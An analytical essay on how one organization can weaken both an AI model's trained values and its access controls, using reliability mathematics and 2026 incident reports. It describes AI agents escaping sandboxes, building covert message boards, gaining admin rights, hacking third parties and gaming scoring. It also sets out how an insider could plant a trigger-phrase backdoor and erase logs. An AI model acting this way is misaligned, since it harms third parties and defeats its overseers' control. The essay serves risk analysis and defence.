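# How One Organization Can Weaken Both an AI Model's Trained Values and Its Access Controls

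## What does it mean for trained values and access controls to fail from one cause?

AI developers, the companies that build large AI models and run them or let others run them, have two broad protections against people who misuse a model and models that act without permission. The first is the model's trained values, which are its tendencies to refuse harmful orders and stay within the task it has been given. The developer creates these tendencies during training by rewarding some kinds of behaviour and discouraging others. The second is access controls, which are technical and procedural limits on which people and programs can use models, networks, data and model weights. The weights are the stored numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model or retrain it. Access controls that keep a model inside its intended environment during training or testing are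 called containment.

Different teams usually look after a model's trained values and its access controls. A training team designs and runs the training that instils the values, and a security team builds, monitors and repairs the access controls. But both teams work for the same management, often towards the same launch date, so a fault in the organization could weaken both safeguards together.

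Suppose an employee of an AI developer wants a model to write and run a program that copies customers' records to his own computer, against company rules. He is an insider, a person with legitimate access to the developer's models or systems. The model he uses at work should refuse. The access controls should deny him any version of the model that would not refuse, and they should also prevent any program he starts from reaching the records. Versions that don't refuse exist for ordinary reasons. A model doesn't refuse reliably until it has been trained to, and researchers sometimes remove the refusals to learn what the model could do if someone misused it.

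If the employee stays with his everyday model, the records leave the company only when the model complies and the access controls let the program through. This is a joint failure, because both safeguards fail on the same occasion. Suppose each fails in one attempt out of a hundred. The records get out once in ten thousand attempts only if the failures are independent, meaning that learning that the model complied would not change anyone's estimate of the chance that the access controls fail. In general, the joint failure rate is the first safeguard's failure rate multiplied by the conditional failure probability, which is the chance that the second safeguard fails given that the first has failed. Under independence, this probability is still 1%. If it is 50%, the records get out once in two hundred attempts, and the second safeguard only halves the risk.

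Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety techniques that each fail independently with probability 0.1 will all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the risk stays at 0.1, as if there were only one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal checks on the actions of AI systems, also multiplies failure probabilities and acknowledges that correlated failure erodes the benefit. It proposes spreading safeguards over different mechanisms, models and organizations. When one developer both trains a model's values and runs its access controls, the mechanisms differ but the same organization is responsible for both.

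### Coincidence, cascade and common cause

Both safeguards can fail on one occasion in three ways, and the employee's case can illustrate each of them.

The first possibility is coincidence. The employee happens on a wording that gets past the refusals, and on the same afternoon a typo in a permissions file opens the customer database. The two failures are independent, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities.

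In a cascading failure, the failure of one safeguard causes the other to fail. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, describes engineering systems in which several components share a load. When one fails, the others must carry more and become more likely to fail too. His example is the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America. At the AI developer, a lapse in the access controls might give the employee a copy of the model without refusals. The training team's work on the everyday model was sound, but the employee can now avoid using that model. A failure of trained values can also cause a failure of access controls, as when a model disregards the limits of its task, searches for a stored password and uses it.

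A common cause is one condition or event that makes both safeguards fail or weaken. Zio's example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which burned cables that several safety systems depended on. In the employee's case, the common cause might be a launch three weeks away. The training team skips a round of tests that would have shown the model complying with requests like his, and the security team postpones its review of who can read the customer database. Neither lapse led to the other, and each team might have done the work without the deadline.

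The remedies differ. Keeping passwords where no model can read them blocks one kind of cascade, but it doesn't stop a launch date from weakening both safeguards. Moving the security team's review out of the launch schedule addresses that problem, though a model could still find a password. A finding that both safeguards failed in one of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic would not show which of the three had happened.

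### The effect of a shared organizational state

Part of the mathematics of common causes comes from attempts to make software reliable through duplication. Engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would not all fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this arrangement with a function they called the intensity of coincident errors, which describes how prone programmers are to introduce faults that make the versions fail together. Because some inputs are hard for everybody, even teams that never speak to each other will tend to fail on the same ones, and joint failures will be more frequent than if the versions failed independently.

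In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. They showed that such diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the benefit of a second version then depends on a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together.

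The same algebra works with the state of an organization in place of the input to a program. Let S be the state of the developer at the time of an attempt: how many people it has for the work, how tired they are, how seriously they take the rules. Let A be the event that the trained values fail and B the event that the access controls fail. If the two failures are independent once S is fixed, then

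P(both fail) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(P(A|S), P(B|S)).

P(A|S) is the chance that the trained values fail when the organization is in state S, and P(B|S) is the chance that the access controls fail in that state. Within any one state, the chance that both fail is P(A|S) times P(B|S). The overall chance that both fail is the average of that product over all states. When both chances rise in the same states, this average is larger than the product of the two average chances, and the difference is the covariance.

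In a made-up example of how large the difference can be, the organization is sound 90% of the time and strained the other 10%.

| State (invented figures) | Share of time | Trained values fail | Access controls fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Strained | 10% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Overall | 100% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.91% |

Each safeguard fails in 3.9% of attempts. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail in 0.15% of attempts. Both actually fail in 0.91%, about six times as often. The difference, 0.76 percentage points, is the covariance of the two failures.

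If the trained values have failed, the access controls have about a 23% chance of failing too, compared with 3.9% if the failures were independent. Strained periods account for 3.0 of the 3.9 percentage points of failure for each safeguard, so once the trained values have failed, there is a 77% chance that the organization is in a strained period. The access controls then fail with probability 0.77 × 30% + 0.23 × 1%, or about 23%. In this model, the first failure has no effect on the second safeguard, but it is evidence that the organization is under strain, which makes both safeguards more likely to fail.

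The strained state accounts for 99% of the joint failures in the example, so improvements that work only in the sound state barely reduce the joint rate. If both teams halve their failure rate in the sound state, from 1% to 0.5%, the joint rate falls from 0.91% to 0.90%. If they instead halve it in the strained state, from 30% to 15%, the joint rate falls to 0.23%.

A third option is to change when the teams are strained without changing any failure rate. If each team is still strained 10% of the time, but independently of the other, the joint failure rate returns to 0.15%. If the strained periods never overlap, the covariance becomes negative and the joint rate falls to 0.07%. Littlewood and Miller's model also allows for this, since two versions developed with sufficiently different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would, although this isn't guaranteed.

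Even with the shared strain, two safeguards are much better than one. The chance of failure is 0.91% with two and 3.9% with one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly found clear evidence that using several versions of a program is more reliable than using one, but no agreement about how much more.

The formula assumes that the two failures are independent once the state is fixed. This assumption doesn't hold in a cascade, where one failure causes the other. If a lapse in access controls gives the employee a model without refusals, for example, the two failures occur together in both sound and strained periods. The complete formula includes a third term for this, the average covariance of the two failures within each state, which the worked example sets to zero. A developer prone to cascades could have a joint failure rate well above 0.91% even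 if the other numbers were the same.

### Measurements on AI safeguards

The closest thing to such a measurement concerns two other layers of protection. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied gates that check an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before it goes ahead. One gate used 174 fixed rules to search the action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others used language models as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

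The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 1.4% of the actions. Both actually missed 1.3%, or 7 actions, so these two different kinds of mechanism failed almost independently. Failures were not independent for two mechanisms of the same kind, a pair of judges that each missed 10.5%. Both judges missed 5.2% of the actions, or 29, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

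Yang also converts such results into a number of equivalent layers, which is how many fully independent gates, each with the pair's typical miss rate, would let through as much as the real pair does. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the separate rates. If an action referred to a human counts as missed, the rules plus one judge are equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09 layers, and two judges to between 1.22 and 1.44. The invented developer's two safeguards in the table differ in mechanism as much as a rule list and a language model do, but the shared strain makes them equivalent to only 1.45 layers, about the same as two similar judges.

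Yang's result for the rules and the judge should not reassure us about trained values and access controls. Yang tested finished gates on one fixed collection of actions, so the data did not capture changes in how carefully an organization does its reviews. The result makes it more plausible that different kinds of safeguards fail independently within a given state of the organization, but the study did not measure the covariance across states that raises the joint failure rate in the table.

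No one tried to beat the gates, either, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. An insider may well know the rules. Of the 1,119 actions, 189 came from areas that the rules did not target, and among those the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have stopped. Yang also ran the gates on another collection, built by a third party, and every gate missed most of the cases. On that collection, the pairs of rules and judge fell only about midway between independence and complete overlap, before adjusting for how hard the cases were.

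Yang also reports a result consistent with the arithmetic of the worked example. Adding a package of rules cut the rule gate's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the larger rule set caught no more of the actions that a panel of three judges let through than the original set did. A team can therefore improve its own safeguard, and report the improvement truthfully, without reducing joint failure.

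Dung and Mai studied correlated failures by argument, asking whether each of seven conditions would defeat each of seven techniques for making models safe. They found that three of the techniques that take few resources to apply, including training on human feedback and training on feedback from another AI, share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same sequence of training steps. They call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and governance controls. One of the seven conditions is a developer's unwillingness to spend money or give up performance for safety. Access controls cost money and slow people down, so the same unwillingness could weaken them too.

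A measured correlation would not by itself show that the organization was to blame, because some attempts are harder to stop than others. A skilled insider will get past both safeguards more often than a clumsy one, even at a well-run company, much as a hard input makes several versions of a program fail. Yang estimated that difficult cases accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the overlap between judges, depending on how he measured difficulty and what he counted as a miss. Anyone who studied joint failures at an AI developer would face the same problem, and would probably overestimate what a reorganization could fix unless they accounted for difficulty.

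### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often summarize this dependence with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. If two components each fail 2% of the time and the beta factor is 0.1, a common cause disables both in 0.2% of cases. That is five times the 0.04% expected if their failures were independent, even without counting the cases where both fail by coincidence.

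The simple version of the model treats a common cause as something that disables both components for certain, like a fire in a shared cable room. Organizational strain is milder. In the worked example, it raises each safeguard's failure rate to 30%, so most attempts during a strained period still don't make both fail. Strain accounts for 77% of each safeguard's failures, but the beta factor that would reproduce the joint failure rate of 0.91% is only about 0.21. Both figures could be described as the "share of failures from a common cause", so anyone who proposes a beta factor for an organization has to say which one they mean.

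Some industries can estimate the number from experience. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives beta factors for petroleum-industry safety equipment from operating records and provides checklists for particular kinds of equipment. Estimating the number for software is harder. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which deals with digital control systems, starts from the problem that common-cause models need operating data that software mostly lacks.

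A published beta factor for an AI developer is hard to find and may not exist. To calculate one, a developer would need to know how often someone seriously tried to defeat each safeguard, how often each failed, and how often both failed on the same occasion. Serious attempts by insiders are presumably rare, and successful ones may go unnoticed. Models and permissions also change between releases, so last year's failures involved different safeguards from the current ones. The 23% in the worked example illustrates how a common cause operates and is not an estimate for any real company.

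### Four organizational causes

Older industries give some guidance on where to look for a shared cause. Watson and Edwards (1979) reviewed common-mode failures, an earlier name for much the same thing, in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries, and found that design and maintenance errors were the main causes. People make those errors under the procedures and pressures their employer sets. At an AI developer, four things could pass such an error to both safeguards.

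- **Staff.** If the same people, or people with the same permissions, can change both the training and the access controls, one person's mistake or bad intent can reach both.
- **Assumptions.** If both teams believe that a model under test has no way to reach the internet, neither will prepare for the day it finds one.
- **Culture.** A company that has become used to small breaches of its own rules will tend to wave through warnings about the model and warnings about its permissions alike.
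- **Incentives.** A launch date, a bonus or a rival's new release can lead both teams to cut back on checks in the same week.

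## Did both safeguards fail together in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its AI models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests of hacking skill. No employee had ordered or authorized the break-ins, so they are evidence about containment and about how reliably models stay within their tasks. They help little in judging whether an employee could steal customers' records.

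In both cases, the model's trained values and its containment failed. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to one failure causing the other, a common cause or coincidence, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. In spring 2026, many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a service that OpenAI hosted internally. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks with tools, began leaving notes for one another on this service in May. The notes grew into a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team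 saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom the team told.

On June 27, a security monitor raised an alarm about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and recognized that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, and they kept using them for another week.

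Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service. Responders investigated the next day, found signs of an administrator-level break-in and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in late May. Security tests resumed on July 7.

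Early on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about further activity inside its own network, and its investigators connected the two incidents on July 20.

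OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the agents before the attack: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The July repair was a reasonable response to a server break-in, but it did not change the model. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day as the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident. That account covers the late-May sighting and the July 5 incident but leaves out the June 27 advice. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether staff had grown used to such warnings, which would make this a case of normalization of deviance.

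### The model's training in the same weeks

Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and work with other agents. Its training began during May and June, when the first message board was active.

Some training tasks in this period were impossible by mistake. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open, so it tried to break into the package service. On other tasks, agents could earn reward by cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward.

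After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) from earlier training. In one run that contributed to the research model, the model probed systems outside its task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

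OpenAI says only that the rewarded probing may have contributed to the model's conduct in July. That caution is warranted because, although we would expect more frequent probing if the rewards reinforced it, the model might also have probed more simply because it was becoming more capable.

ExploitGym then gave the agents many apparently impossible tasks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

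Independent evidence for this last stage comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the three researchers learned during six days at OpenAI and from more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI. None of the three took payment from OpenAI.

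OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the July message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined.

The agents' reasoning makes it hard to argue that they misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their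 scores. Some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

The investigators could not examine how things reached that point. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. But the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided before July 7, and of how probing rose during training, still comes from OpenAI.

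### How the two failures at OpenAI were connected

The clearest connection is that each safeguard's failure contributed to the other's. In May and June, containment was already failing while OpenAI was training the model, so agents could practise going around their limits and sometimes earned reward for it.

OpenAI says the agents that built the second message board were trained while the first board and the unintended route to the internet existed. It also believes that rewarded communication during training likely made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. On this account, a failure of access controls helped to weaken the trained values, and the weakened values then made the access controls fail again. The insider's cascade in the earlier example would end once he lost his copy of the model without refusals, but repairing the package service on July 5 did not end the cascade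 at OpenAI, because the model had already learned the habit.

The cascade does not explain how the habit began, because there was no message board to learn from when an agent left the first request for a missing file on May 12. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which cooperating with other agents is useful. That training could have had the same effect in a sealed network, so the leak may only have strengthened a habit that began elsewhere. To find out how much the leak strengthened it, OpenAI would have to train the same model again with working containment, and it has not reported doing so.

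One decision also weakened both safeguards. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the protections it uses for its commercial models, because it wanted to measure the limits of what the models could do. It switched off the classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous activity, and left out the standing instructions that encourage its commercial models to stay within bounds. Its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests either.

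In later experiments, OpenAI found that its commercial instructions and tools could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If these figures are right, the decision made misconduct more likely and the containment failure harder to notice.

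OpenAI produced both figures itself, and Wijk and colleagues did not test the safeguards. OpenAI calls some of the experiments preliminary, and it improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A hundredfold reduction also might not have been enough. If it had applied equally to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained, and a single agent set up the July message board.

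Leaving out the classifier was hard to avoid, since a test of hacking skill that includes a classifier against hacking would mostly measure the classifier. But the test's purpose did not require OpenAI to leave out a monitor that only alerts staff, because such a monitor would not change the model's score. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing.

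Poor handling of warnings was a second common cause, although it prolonged the two failures more than it created them. An agent on a forbidden message board is a sign of both a fault in the model's training and a hole in the network. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. The sightings in May and June could have prompted OpenAI to change the training and repair the network, but it reports doing neither before July 5, when its staff repaired only the network. Its new response plan is meant to specify which teams must take part in such cases and who can stop a run.

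Other causes were separate. The package service was another company's product and had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the public internet. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym gave agents a reason to cheat but were unrelated to the holes in the network.

### Anthropic's incidents at an outside partner

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

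One outside partner had built all the tests involved. Each model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

Anthropic's promised follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), examines three of the cases closely. The company's researchers read the transcripts, and they also reran the models from points partway through and changed the evidence the models saw, to see whether they would act differently.

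| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security vendor's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In reruns with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often |
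| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, later recognized the mistake and stopped. In most reruns, it continued |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could access was simulated. In September, it changed its diagnosis and concluded that the models' own reasoning was biased toward interpretations that let them continue, and that the models were reckless, meaning willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. The harm therefore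 required both the models' trained values and the access controls to fail.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a contrasting incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. The model's trained values failed, but its internet access was not a lapse in containment, because the institute had granted it deliberately.

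### Anthropic's training backlog

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes weaknesses in both containment and training. In the tests, the company had relied largely on a single layer of containment, the configuration of the test environment. In training, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A training environment is a task that a model practises on, with tools and a scoring rule, and a flawed one can reward cheating. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide whether each flag was correct, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

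Anthropic had acted on some of these problems before the incidents became known. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the system that ran them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking.

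Access controls were under similar strain that month. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden defences because it judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left their usual projects to help. By the company's account, both safeguards had fallen behind at the same time and for much the same reason: models, tasks and infrastructure were multiplying faster than people could check them.

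This is the closest either company comes to describing the strained state in the worked example. It also shows that shared management can strengthen both safeguards together, since the same leaders were able to move people from other work to each problem.

The hardening effort did not cover tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened. Anthropic's procedures were at fault, although its own network was not. Anthropic gave the partner models that lacked their usual protections and generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Its post about the incidents attributes them partly to a failure of operational security. The post also states that Anthropic's "internal security posture was not a contributing factor to the July 30 incidents." This is right in the narrow sense that the open internet connection was in a partner's environment, so the models did not have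 to break out of Anthropic's systems.

To find out how flawed environments can affect a model, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments. For each one, either a model had exploited it in an actual training run or a reviewer had found it exploitable. Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulations where another language model made up the result of every action, so nothing real was at risk.

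The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and third parties. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward it. Anthropic ran the security simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree.

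This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's review of old transcripts because it compares the model with an earlier version of itself, and the obvious difference between the two versions is the added training. It supports the claim that careless work by a training team can produce a model that attacks access controls. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's released models, because the researchers chose the 80 environments for their flaws, whereas the April freeze turned up faults in just over a tenth of the production mix. The attacks also took place only in simulation, where a model may behave differently.

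### How far Anthropic's two failures were connected

In August, Anthropic suspected that leftover flaws in its training environments were at least partly to blame for the July 30 incidents. The September assessment gave this idea only limited support. Researchers found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. They found examples of it in training, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. The models' recklessness might still have come from flawed environments. For now, the link between these flaws and the incidents is a plausible hypothesis, and the evidence for it is less direct than OpenAI's record of rewarded probing.

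The timing also makes a single common cause less likely. Anthropic says its vetting system was under strain by spring 2026, but the earliest of the four incidents happened in January. The company's account also doesn't connect its backlog to a partner's configuration error. The lapse in containment and the faults in the models seem to have largely separate causes.

The configuration error did make the models' judgment worse in one respect. The models were told they had no internet access, but the connection was open, so a model that found itself online had some reason to suspect a simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that the design of the tests contributed in this way. This would be a minor case of a containment failure weakening the effect of trained values. It cannot have mattered much for Mythos 5, which kept attacking in reruns that made the real internet easier to recognize. The instructions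 also did not state which systems were in scope, which probably mattered more for Opus 4.7, since that model became more restrained when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorized.

Nobody was watching when either failure occurred. Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards allowed runs to continue for between 10 and 34 hours of active work and left the January case undiscovered until August, though it did not cause the open connection or the recklessness. Anthropic has since installed monitors that can block an action during a test, and it reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

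METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The initial agreement gave it wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026. It published two other pieces on Anthropic that autumn, but neither substitutes for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a document that Anthropic had written, and the company could veto the review's publication. The other piece was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

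### Whether capability outran both teams

Greater model capability could instead explain why both safeguards weaken together, even if both teams work as well as before. More capable models find more ways to cheat in training and more holes in a network. Capability would then be a common cause, like a hard input that makes several versions of a program fail, and reorganizing the teams could do little about it.

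The pace of development gives this explanation some support. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

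OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Anthropic found that one new type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

But capability cannot explain the advice that OpenAI's on-call staff gave on June 27, when they had already identified the message board and could have stopped the run. Nor does it explain why OpenAI ran these tests without monitors that it used elsewhere. At Anthropic, models reached the internet through a connection that was already open, and one was an early version of a model older than the others.

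The two OpenAI models were similar in scale, yet Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the research model's particular training mattered. The comparison is rough, though, because models of similar scale can differ in skill and the 5% is not adjusted for how many agents ran on each model.

In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If growing capability were enough to erode trained values, the newer models should have behaved worse.

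Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a larger test called Siren, in which Anthropic deliberately left weaknesses in its sandboxes and placed useful credentials and files outside them. Mythos 5 misused these in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the four newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that these rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use.

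The newer models may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being tested. The four newest models raised that possibility in 43% to 67% of the Siren scenarios, compared with 29% to 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether training or suspicion made the newer models more careful. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree on the same question about the incident at the institute. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that training inevitably fails as models become more capable.

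Capability and organization are also connected, because companies decide how quickly to train new models and how much to check first. In April, Anthropic froze changes to training until its reviewers could catch up, but the freeze did not cover the tests at the outside partner. OpenAI paused some training and moved staff to security and alignment work only after the attack on Hugging Face.

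## How do shared staff and shared permissions link the two safeguards?

In the 2026 incidents, models got past their limits without being told to. An employee who wanted a model to do this might need much less ingenuity if his job let him change both what the model learns and what it can reach. An honest employee who works on both safeguards may also introduce the same mistake into each, because he misunderstands something that affects both.

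### Four kinds of overlap

In the simplest case, one person works on both safeguards. At a small developer, the engineer who writes training tasks may also set up the sandboxes where the model practises them. If she wrongly believes that a sandbox has no internet connection, she won't close the connection or think to train the model not to use it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) seeks to prevent a more dangerous version of this overlap. It recommends giving AI's hacking skills first to the people who secure critical systems. At an AI developer, that group should exclude executives and anyone who works on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Someone in both roles could plant a hidden loyalty in a model and would also know about security flaws in the network before anyone had fixed them.

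A manager can link the safeguards without working on either. Suppose one director approves both exceptions to the rules on training data and requests for access to model weights. If she has decided that a project is harmless, she will probably grant both of its requests. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret changes to AI systems, warns that dishonest executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them.

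Even teams with different staff and managers may share administrator permissions. One account might be able to change training data, copy model weights and edit the audit logs, which record who did what. A person who steals the account's password, or a model that finds it, gets all of those powers. OpenAI's agents did gain administrator rights over the package service.

Emergencies can create unplanned overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved staff to security work in 2026. A researcher who moves this way needs new permissions at once, and her old ones may stay active because removing them is less urgent. She may also end up reviewing a system she built.

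Copies of one AI model can link the two safeguards, as shared staff and permissions do, if they write training tasks in one department and review security changes in another. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model with its own aims could tamper with its successor's training.

### An insider with both permissions

Suppose the employee who wants to copy customers' records works on post-training and also received administrator rights over the company's storage during a staffing crisis.

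An employee who both trains the model and administers its access controls can weaken both safeguards. In his training role, he can add examples that teach the model to obey any request containing a particular phrase. A hidden trigger like this is called a backdoor. The model still refuses as it should when the phrase is absent, so colleagues who test its refusals see nothing wrong. As an administrator, he can give his own project permission to read the customer database, and he can delete the log entries for both changes.

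The two safeguards back each other up only if someone who defeats one still faces a separate obstacle. For this employee, both obstacles are settings he can change.

Suppose, for illustration, that each safeguard fails independently in 1% of ordinary attempts, and that one attempt in a thousand comes from somebody with both permissions, who always succeeds. Each safeguard's failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, which a team measuring only its own safeguard would barely notice, but the joint failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.11%.

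The employee doesn't strictly need the training job, since access to the weights would let him run a version without refusals or privately retrain the model to make one. Administrator rights over weights and data are therefore enough to threaten both safeguards. Tampering with the official training helps him if he wants colleagues or customers to run the compromised model. Even if a developer separates its training and security teams, a single security administrator who can copy the weights could still remove the refusals privately.

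Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt secret changes to a model, though this is their judgement and not a measured rate. They reason that criminal penalties deter employees, but that legitimate access and knowledge of the systems make it easier to succeed. They also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Outsiders can slip such documents into public data, but tampering with post-training usually requires inside access.

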